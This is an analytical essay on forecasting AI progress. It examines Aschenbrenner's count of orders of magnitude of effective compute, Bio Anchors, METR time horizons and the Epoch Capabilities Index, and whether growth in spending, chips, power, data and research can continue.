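Aschenbrenner doesn't attach probabilities to his ranges. If each range were an 80% interval and their errors were independent, the 80% interval for the total would be 3.4 to 5.6 orders of magnitude, and his wider range would be about a 91% interval.

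The errors in the estimates of physical compute and efficiency are probably at least partly shared, because the same investment pays for large training runs, experiments and researchers. If investors lost interest, both would grow more slowly than forecast. Methods whose gains depend on scale link the errors further, because slower growth in compute would also reduce those gains. The forecast's wide range is therefore more reasonable than it would be if the errors were independent.

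Errors in measuring past progress can partly cancel. If an analyst overestimates a recent model's training compute by a factor of two, its methods will look half as efficient as they are, and multiplying the two terms removes the error. The total can therefore be more reliable than the separate estimates of compute and efficiency. If a forecast extends each term separately and growth in compute changes, the errors no longer fully cancel.

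The choice of efficiency estimate matters far more than the correlation. Ho's guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, equals 1 OOM a year, with a range of 0.3 to 1.7. Over four years, efficiency contributes 4 OOMs, with a range of 1.2 to 6.8. Adding Aschenbrenner's 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute, and treating the errors as independent, gives a central total of 6.5 OOMs, with a range of 3.7 to 9.3.

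Efficiency accounts for about 97% of the variance (the squared half-width) of this total, compared with 80% with Aschenbrenner's ranges. Even if we knew that physical compute would grow by exactly 2.5 OOMs, the range would still be 3.7 to 9.3 to one decimal place. Better data on chips and spending would therefore barely narrow the range.

This calculation assumes that efficiency grows at the same unknown rate every year. The resulting wide range is the right one because most of the uncertainty is about the underlying rate. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the range for efficiency would be half as wide, at 2.6 to 5.4 OOMs. The central total of 6.5 isn't directly comparable with Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5, because Ho's estimate includes post-training.

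### One scale for every gain

Even if two gains don't overlap or depend on each other, we can add them only if they are measured in the same capability. Chain of thought doesn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text, so it adds 0 OOMs when measured by loss. According to *Situational Awareness*, it can add more than 1 OOM on maths and reasoning problems. Aschenbrenner's efficiency rate comes from image recognition and text prediction, while his examples of unhobbling involve maths, coding and people's preferences, so adding them would combine several different measures of capability into one total.

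Some changes, like the agent's use of laboratory equipment, have no natural value on this scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RLHF, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the ability to handle images or sound as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

A new paradigm can cause the same problem on a single test. In an invented example, an old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 20, and both score 40 with 10²⁴ FLOP. Two models trained with the new method, using 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, score 80 and 100. The old method would need 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP to match them. From the first model to the second, effective compute therefore grows by 2 OOMs if the old method is the reference, but by only 1 if the new method is. If the old method could never score above 70, effective compute relative to it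 would be undefined for both models.

METR (2026) describes similar limits for a related measure, the amount an agent has to spend to reach a fixed score. This amount is finite only if the agent can reach the score. Progress cuts spending by the same proportion at every score only if the relative costs of different scores stay the same.

Estimates of effective compute growth can depend heavily on which model family is the reference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. This is equivalent to effective compute growing by a factor of exp(0.55/k) a year, where k is the slope of capability against the natural log of compute. With Meta's LLaMA 2 family as the reference, k is 0.20 and effective compute grows about 16x a year. With LLaMA 3.1, k is 0.12 and the growth is 98x. Over four years, the same benchmark progress would count as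 4.8 OOMs with the first reference and 8.0 with the second. Each value of k comes from only four models, so some of the difference may be noise.

Aschenbrenner compares the 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 with about 5 more by 2027. This comparison works only if an OOM means the same thing in both periods, which requires one reference method throughout or methods whose advantages don't change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers could keep recording rapid gains relative to an old method without improving on current models. The safest reference for a forecast that starts at GPT-4 is therefore GPT-4's own method, though it may stop working as a reference if later models do things that no enlarged GPT-4 could.

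The case for using effective compute anyway is that a rough common unit is better than none. Different abilities tend to improve together, even though capability isn't a single quantity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number in the *Rosetta Stone* paper explains about 81% of the variation in models' results on average. It fits less well where developers specialise. For example, it underestimates Claude models at coding and overestimates them on a test that involves images.

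Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the unit in this approximate way, estimating that an OOM of effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, "with big error bars". Someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of people. The estimate comes partly from exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 improved by similar steps in competitive programming and maths, again with probably about ten times more compute at each step. The similar results from two different kinds of training give some support for a common unit, although the compute figures are partly guesses and all the tests have clear right answers.

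People's intuitions have also often been wrong when growth is this fast. Aschenbrenner wrote his essay after a quiet year in which some people had concluded that progress was stalling, while the next generation of models was still in development. His count gave a reason to expect much larger models. Even its low end of 3 OOMs is at least five times the number of OOMs that Moore's law alone would add in four years on his figures. A threefold error in one term is about half an OOM, which is a tenth of a total of 5 but nearly half of a single year's growth. The unit is therefore much less useful for comparing models released a few months apart.

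## From a total to a capability and a date

Even if we know that effective compute will grow by five OOMs, we need a link between compute and capability to forecast what the resulting models will be able to do. Aschenbrenner makes the link by comparing the next increase in compute with the last one. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson instead estimated how much compute a particular capability requires, which gives a date for that capability once we know how fast compute is growing. More recent forecasts extend a curve fitted to compute and measured performance.

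### Repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Situational Awareness* also compares speeds, with AI developing roughly three times as fast as a child. A preschooler takes about 12 years to finish high school, and OpenAI's models took four. At that pace, four more years of AI progress would match a person's development from 17 to 29, an age by which some people have a PhD and a few years of work experience.

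But people learn different things in those two periods. A child learns to read, calculate and reason about abstract subjects between 5 and 17, while a future researcher specialises between 17 and 29, mostly by working on long projects and finding out what went wrong. Aschenbrenner lists long-term memory and the ability to spend a week on a problem among the things 2024 models lacked. The analogy works only if more compute, or more unhobbling, produces these abilities as reliably as it produced competence in school subjects.

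The best argument for extending the trend anyway is that people have often underestimated it. When researchers released the MATH problems in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters then predicted the best score for June 2022, and the actual score of about 50% was above the top of their range. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what models can't do, but test scores are much easier to forecast than the ability to do a job.

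Equal increases in compute may also bring very unequal gains in usefulness. On many tests, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. In this invented example, a model improves by the same amount at each step:

| Steps of progress | Success rate | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 2 | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99% | 4 points |

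The model may be useful after two steps to someone who can easily check the results, but it is of little use before the third to someone who needs it to be right 95% of the time. Even if each step took exactly one OOM, we would need to know the task and how much reliability it needs to tell which step would matter most.

Aschenbrenner also expects AI's usefulness to grow unevenly. He predicts a "sonic boom" in its economic value, because companies have to change how they work to use a chatbot but could hire an AI drop-in remote worker much as they hire a person. Most of the value could then arrive with the last small improvement.

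*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a more careful form of the analogy, which uses the difference between two familiar models as a unit. Its capability scores are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.16 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 2.65 for GPT-5, so o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These scores make the size of a jump measurable, but Anson Ho and his co-authors admit it's hard to say what a model two such jumps ahead could do.

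### Bio Anchors: how much compute is enough?

Instead of relying on a previous jump, Cotra tried in 2020 to estimate the total amount of compute that AGI would require. People usually call her report Bio Anchors because it bases the estimate on biology. Scott Alexander outlines the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. With the last step spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
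2. Estimate how many FLOP it would take, with the methods of the time, to train a neural network that does as much computation as the brain when it runs. Different biological comparisons give very different answers, so the result is a range of possible requirements, each with a probability.
3. Lower these requirements each year as algorithms improve.
4. Project how many FLOP a developer could afford each year, given cheaper computation, a growing economy and a rising share of the economy going to AI.
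5. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could meet by then.

The last step gives the chance that AGI would be affordable by a given year. The median forecast is the year in which that chance reaches 50%, which for Bio Anchors was about 2053.

This is a clear improvement on the analogy because the required amount is explicit, so critics can dispute it. The weak point is the assumption that a comparison with the brain can show how much training a machine needs. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, warned readers not to treat the model's output as the most likely year. Advanced AI could take much longer if developers can't get training data for some crucial tasks, or if machines can't learn those tasks by trial and error at all. It could also come much sooner if someone found a design that needs far less trial and error than the model assumes.

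Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training techniques, extended this approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that it would take 4 OOMs more effective compute to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AGI, which he defined as AI that could do all of these tasks as well as a human professional.

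Davidson's model also includes a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the development of better AI. At a steady 1 OOM a year, his 4 OOMs would take four years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected them to take about three, and thought significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. His model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

We can use Davidson's estimate to check Aschenbrenner's. If going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% takes 4 OOMs, then 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4 would be enough for AGI only if GPT-4 was already within 1 OOM of the 20% level. Davidson's 4 OOMs is a guess, but the comparison shows how much Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on GPT-4's capabilities.

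### Why the Bio Anchors dates were so late

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. In the February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report. By Epoch AI's figures, physical compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0x, so effective compute grows 10.7x a year (the two factors are rounded), or 1.03 OOMs.

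Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and the price of compute would fall, although both ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Alexander concludes that their main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3x a year.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also considered a 2013 study of six other fields, where the equivalent figure ranged from 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate for AGI because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards AGI, and because AGI might require separate advances in, say, vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other and that readers might well want to change it.

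A gain of 1.3x a year means that the compute needed halves about every 32 months, twice the halving time in her main source, Hernandez and Brown. She assumed 0.11 OOMs a year, compared with 0.23 at Hernandez and Brown's rate and 0.48 at Epoch AI's. About a third of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's came from her adjustment, and two-thirds came from starting with Hernandez and Brown's rate.

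Alexander attributes the slow rate in that study to AlexNet's score being an easy target, whereas leading developers work on hard ones. This is plausible, but the one harder ImageNet target that Hernandez and Brown reported gave almost the same rate. The figure of 3.0x is also much less certain than the comparison suggests.

To see how much the growth rate matters, we can write the forecast as

date = starting date + OOMs still needed / OOMs gained per year

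Suppose a developer starts in January 2020 with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The table gives the year effective compute would reach each of three invented requirements for AGI. In the last column, growth falls to 0.3 OOM per year starting in 2030.

| Effective FLOP required | 3.6x compute and 1.3x efficiency (0.67 OOM a year) | 3.6x compute and 3.0x efficiency (1.03 OOMs a year) | 1.03 OOMs a year until 2030, then 0.3 |
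|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2029 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10³³ | 2034 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10³⁶ | 2038 | 2032 | 2037 |

Correcting the efficiency rate shortens every wait by about 35%, so it moves distant dates more than near ones. Applying the same cut to the 33 years between Cotra's report and her median date moves the median to the early 2040s. This is only a rough check, since her growth rates weren't constant, but it supports Alexander's diagnosis that efficiency was a large part of the error. It also suggests that there were other errors, because he says current forecasts start in the late 2020s. The required amount of compute may have been too high as well.

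The table also shows that the requirement affects the date less when growth is fast. In the middle column, an error of 3 OOMs (a factor of a thousand) in the requirement moves the date by only about three years. Once growth slows, the same error can move it by eight.

### Spreading uncertainty over OOMs instead of years

Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI would arrive soon. This decade didn't seem special to him, so he thought a forecaster should spread the probability over many decades. In an addendum to the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he explains that he changed his mind because we should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI will take, and developers are adding OOMs of effective compute unusually fast. He expected them to add over 10 this decade, followed by much slower growth once companies can't multiply their spending any further.

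In probabilities, the claim is

chance of AGI in a year = chance per OOM × OOMs gained that year

Suppose AGI is equally likely to need any amount up to 20 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, so each OOM has a 5% chance. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from 2024 to 2030 and by 0.25 OOM a year after that.

| Period | OOMs gained | Chance that AGI arrives | Chance per year |
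|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2030 | 7 | 35% | 5% |
| 2031–2050 | 5 | 25% | 1.25% |
| 2051–2082 | 8 | 40% | 1.25% |

Spreading the probability evenly over the same 59 years would give only a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Counting in OOMs roughly triples that chance without any claim that AGI is close, but the median date in the example is still 2042. Aschenbrenner likewise says that people can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the single most likely year should be late this decade or soon after.

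The conclusion follows only if a good share of the probability falls on compute requirements that the projected growth can meet. If AGI needed between 10 and 30 OOMs more than GPT-4, the same growth would give no chance of AGI by 2030. The estimate of when AGI is most likely to arrive therefore depends on the assumption that the requirement is modest, which the argument can't establish.

It also assumes that enough effective compute will produce AGI. If AGI needs an ability that known methods don't provide at any scale, such as learning continuously on the job, its arrival date depends partly on when researchers discover how to provide that ability. More compute would help them run experiments, but the count of OOMs may not predict when they will succeed. Aschenbrenner's argument is a good reason not to treat AGI as equally likely to arrive in every decade, but it gives much less support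 to a particular year such as 2027.

### Two measures of capability

To replace guesses about AGI with data, we need a measure of capability that covers several generations of models. The two that forecasters use most are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The formula is

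score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the example above. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

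A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as their sets of benchmarks overlap enough. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fix the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0. They also fix its slope at 1. The published ECI is a rescaled version of C, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.

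The method uses no information about compute or release dates, so it can be used to test whether compute predicts capability. But its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a 20-point rise has no direct meaning in terms of work.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that we can write as

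chance of success = σ(b(log₂ H − log₂ T))

T is the time a person needs to complete the task, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If H is 60 minutes and b is 0.6, the model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, meaning it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about that long. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do tasks that take a person an hour, or that the model takes an hour to do them.

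The two measures agree fairly well. The *Rosetta Stone* paper fits

H = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with H in minutes, and finds that capability scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4's score of 1.60 gives a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about 3 hours. The conversion magnifies errors, though. Adding just 0.1 to a model's score lengthens its estimated horizon by 45%.

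Forecasts that use time horizons depend mainly on the doubling time. In METR's example, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, so reaching one month of human work, about 167 hours, takes eight doublings. At METR's original rate of one doubling every 218 days, that would happen 4.8 years after o1's release. Tadepalli cites a newer METR estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, which would shorten the time to 2.9 years. Starting with a horizon twice as long would remove only one doubling, or four to seven months.

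### What five OOMs would do for time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues connect the time horizon to effective compute, A × C. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies a power law:

H = constant × (A × C)^γ

The estimate of γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families is about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within the two families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training text.

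We can apply this relation to Aschenbrenner's count, starting from the 4-minute horizon for GPT-4.

| Growth in effective compute after GPT-4 | Increase in horizon | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 23x | 1.4 hours |
| 5 OOMs | 190x | 12 hours |
| 6 OOMs | 530x | 33 hours |
| 7.5 OOMs | 2,500x | About a working month |

By this relation, the 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's best guess would produce models that succeed half the time on tasks of about a day and a half. That is far short of an agent that can work alone on a project for weeks, so most of the difference would have to come from unhobbling.

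Horizons have grown faster than the relation predicts. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that they have grown about 10x a year since 2024, compared with about 3x before. If effective compute also grew about 10x a year, γ would be close to 1 instead of 0.454. According to the post, this match is probably a coincidence. Reinforcement learning is a likelier explanation, since neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is a family of reasoning models. A curve fitted to one generation of methods can therefore give badly wrong predictions for the next.

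A longer horizon isn't the same as more useful work, either. Tadepalli tries to estimate the work automated from the horizon by assuming that the amount of work falls with task length according to a power law. His central estimate implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. If an OOM of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, it would automate about 75% of that work. Each OOM would bring a smaller absolute gain than the one before, because less work would remain.

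Taken literally, Tadepalli's power law implies that the eight doublings from o1 to a one-month horizon would leave less than 0.1% of the work that remained at o1's level, which is hard to believe. He estimated the power law from 96 of METR's tasks, and benchmark tasks can easily include fewer long and messy projects than a researcher's job does. At the low end of his range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work.

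Whitfill and colleagues built their model mainly to ask what happens if growth in compute slows. Since algorithmic progress in their model eventually slows in the same proportion as compute growth, horizon growth does too:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

with growth measured in OOMs a year. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

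They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than under the old trend, a longer delay because more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown.

Tadepalli, drawing on work by Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46% of past growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress and the rest to training compute. That share is consistent with their efficiency estimate of 3.5x a year if training compute grew about 4.4x a year. It is unrelated to the similar figure of 0.454. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, algorithmic progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, so horizons would not keep growing at 46% of their old rate.

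The model's main weakness is leaving out researchers' labour. Adding human labour makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. Automated researchers could matter much more. But the data show some levelling off for the largest models, and when Whitfill and colleagues include this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

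### Can models do an AI researcher's work?

As of late October 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast that models could do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 had about 14 months left. The forecast looked fairly good on benchmarks. METR's 80% horizon had risen from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Benjamin Todd later estimated, from an internal Anthropic index, that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

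Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that these numbers greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. The models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment Naam made for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

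Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times as fast. If company data measure tasks by an expert's time, this could account for a factor of 10, leaving a gap of about 3x to 4x. The rest may come from the choice of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and many tasks in real research can't be marked that way.

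The choice between the two kinds of data greatly changes the forecast. The table assumes that both 80% horizons double every 131 days, which is METR's rate for 50% horizons since 2023.

| Starting point | 80% horizon reaches a 40-hour week | 80% horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: 4 hours in early 2026 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks: 16 minutes in October 2026 | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 |

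OpenAI's figure would have to double about every two months to reach one week by the end of 2027. Naam reports that between June and October 2026 the figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts, so even the dates in the second row may be too early.

The company data has limitations. Researchers choose which tasks to give an AI, and they probably choose harder ones as models improve, so the success rate at a given length could stay flat while the models get better. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend. And an agent that fails often can still be very useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. After its own investigation, METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which would be surprising if the models helped only with trivial tasks.

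Aschenbrenner's forecast, however, was about models doing researchers' jobs, which is a higher standard than speeding researchers up. Naam's data are a more relevant test of it than METR's benchmark because they come from actual research work. In those data, models in late 2026 still failed one time in five on research tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

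## Whether the growth rates can continue

Companies have achieved the growth rates in Aschenbrenner's count by rapidly increasing the money, chips, electricity, training data and researchers they devote to AI. If those inputs grow more slowly, so will effective compute. But AI systems could take over part of the research, and efficiency might then improve faster than it ever has.

### Aschenbrenner's own case for a slowdown

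*Situational Awareness* argues that most of this decade's gains can happen only once. In the addendum to his first chapter, Aschenbrenner gives a reason for each part of the count:

- **Spending:** He expects clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks companies can't go much higher. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year.
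- **Chips:** AI hardware has improved faster than Moore's law because designers switched to GPUs, adapted them to Transformers and used less precise numbers. Once chips are fully specialised, this extra improvement ends.
- **Research:** By then, most of the talented people in science and engineering who could work on AI will already be doing so. He considers this the hardest part to predict.

We can estimate the size of the slowdown by applying his limits to the earlier breakdown of growth in physical compute.

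| Source of growth | Recent rate (OOMs a year) | After the scale-up (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per month of training | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Length of the run | 0.15 | 0 |
| Computation per dollar | 0.17 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.11–0.16 |

The last column assumes that spending grows 2% a year and uses Aschenbrenner's figure for Moore's law, 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. At those rates, gaining one OOM of physical compute would take six to nine years instead of about 17 months.

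The limit on spending is probably a few years away. Epoch AI put the cost of the New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion. If spending on the largest site grew 2.5x a year from that level, it would reach $1 trillion in about 3.7 years, or around 2030. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts for the 2030s, but not his forecast for 2027.

Some gains from unhobbling may run out sooner. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

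### Money, chips and power

Money for training runs was not getting scarcer in 2026. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x when he wrote in 2026. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5x a year. Revenue isn't profit, but growth this fast makes it much easier to finance the next run. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says the sale could be the largest of its kind ever.

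The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Its revenue had been growing about 10x a year, while OpenAI's had been growing 3x to 4x. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace. No industry could sustain such rates for long, because at 8x a year, $100 billion of revenue would become $6.4 trillion in two years.

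The supply of chips has depended on a large existing industry. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT came out, mostly for video games, and could move factory capacity from other chips to AI. The world's supply of AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and spring 2026, or nearly 5x a year, about the same rate as training compute. But factories can switch to AI chips only once, and further growth then requires new factories, which take years to build.

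By 2026 demand for computing capacity was straining supply. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic, whose attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times. The company also arranged to use Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI couldn't put to good use. The shortage affects the OOM count because chips used to serve customers can't also be used for training or experiments. It also gives companies a strong reason to build more capacity, so it doesn't show that growth has ended.

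Electricity supply is a more physical limit on growth. In the cluster timetable from Aschenbrenner's later chapter, the largest site uses about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. A site running at 100 gigawatts all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of US annual electricity generation. One more OOM on the same chips would take about twice the country's output. More efficient chips would help, but the tenfold increases every two years would have to end soon after 2030.

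Developers may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported the call, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

A short pause in growth would hardly change a count of OOMs that covers many years. At 5x a year, three months without growth in training compute lowers the total by 0.17 OOM, or a factor of 1.5. The loss may be temporary if the developer keeps installing chips during the pause, because its next run can use all of them. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would matter far more because it would end the growth.

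### What happened to the data shortage

Aschenbrenner thought a shortage of training text could make his forecast seriously wrong in either direction. *Situational Awareness* notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Public code repositories held perhaps a few trillion. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the essay cites research in which the benefit had almost disappeared after 16 passes.

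Hoffmann's rule implies about 20 tokens per parameter for an ordinary dense model. Combined with C ≈ 6ND, this gives the amount of text such a model would need for a given amount of compute, and so a rough idea of how soon the shortage would matter.

| Training compute | Text needed | Passes through 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 8 trillion tokens | 0.3 |
| 2 OOMs more | 80 trillion tokens | 2.7 |
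| 3 OOMs more | 260 trillion tokens | 8.6 |

Web text could therefore have supported 2 OOMs of growth with some repetition, even if much of it is low quality. At 3 OOMs, a developer would depend heavily on repeated text and would need to repeat code far more.

The shortage of text had not stalled progress by late 2026. Developers turned to synthetic data, reinforcement learning and material written by paid experts, much as Aschenbrenner had expected. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if a lack of text were holding them back.

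The most recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that a lack of data, compute or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

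So developers have largely replaced free text with data they have to pay for, which makes data another input whose growth depends on spending.

### Why efficiency gains need more and more research

Improvements in methods also depend on growing inputs, because researchers can make each discovery only once, and the next improvement of the same size usually takes more work. Tadepalli mentions that developers have already used up the gains from removing duplicated text from training data and from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

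Economists describe how efficiency depends on research effort with a parameter r, the returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. A company therefore has to keep multiplying its cumulative research effort to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

AI companies have done this mainly by hiring. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4x a year and efficiency 2.5x, which gives an r of about 1.07. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need nearly a million in eight years.

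If hiring stopped but everyone kept working, efficiency would improve 1.9x in the first year, 1.5x in the second, and about 1.3x in each of the next two. The early gains would still be large because, after years of 2.4x annual growth, all the research so far would equal only about 14 months of work by the current staff. Over four years, efficiency would improve about 5x, or 0.7 OOM, compared with 40x, or 1.6 OOMs, at a constant rate of 2.5x a year.

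Researchers also need compute for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, when growth in experimental compute slows, efficiency growth eventually slows in proportion. Scale-dependent methods would add to the slowdown, since their gains grow only as training runs get larger.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates both the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled every year.

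Compute budgets have grown faster than the requirements of even the more compute-intensive innovations. Those requirements double each year, an increase of 0.3 OOM, which is less than half the yearly growth in the largest training runs. If a laboratory's budget stopped growing at 16 times what such an innovation requires today, the laboratory could meet the rising requirement for another four years.

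Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His catalogue of methods is good evidence against an immediate halt, but it covers only pre-training methods in two openly described model families. Because it lists only successful methods, it also can't show how much compute developers used on ideas that failed, and automated researchers might produce many more failed ideas.

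### The claim of five OOMs in one year

Aschenbrenner's second chapter describes the opposite possibility. *Situational Awareness* claims that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, which he puts at 5 or more OOMs, into a year or less. The argument runs as follows:

1. By 2027, AI companies will have tens of millions of GPUs, enough to run AI systems that do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers.
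2. A leading laboratory had only a few hundred researchers in 2024, so research effort would rise by a factor of very roughly a million.
3. Even with limited compute for experiments, this should make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast.
4. Ten times the usual 0.5 OOM a year is 5 OOMs.

AI research can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. The better methods then allow more automated research than the next doubling requires. If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process fades out.

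Aschenbrenner thinks the condition holds. By his trend, efficiency improved 100x in four years, and he guesses that research effort at a leading laboratory grew about 10x, which gives an r of 2. If we instead use Tadepalli's 2.4x a year for staff growth, effort rises 31x in four years and r falls to 1.3.

He adds that a one-time jump in research effort could be enough even if r is below 1. The table shows how large a jump would be needed for 5 OOMs in a year, ignoring any further acceleration during that year.

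| Returns to research (r) | Increase in useful research effort needed |
|---|---|
| 2 (Aschenbrenner's figures) | 550x |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 55,000x |
| 0.45 (low end of Tadepalli's range) | 150 billion x |

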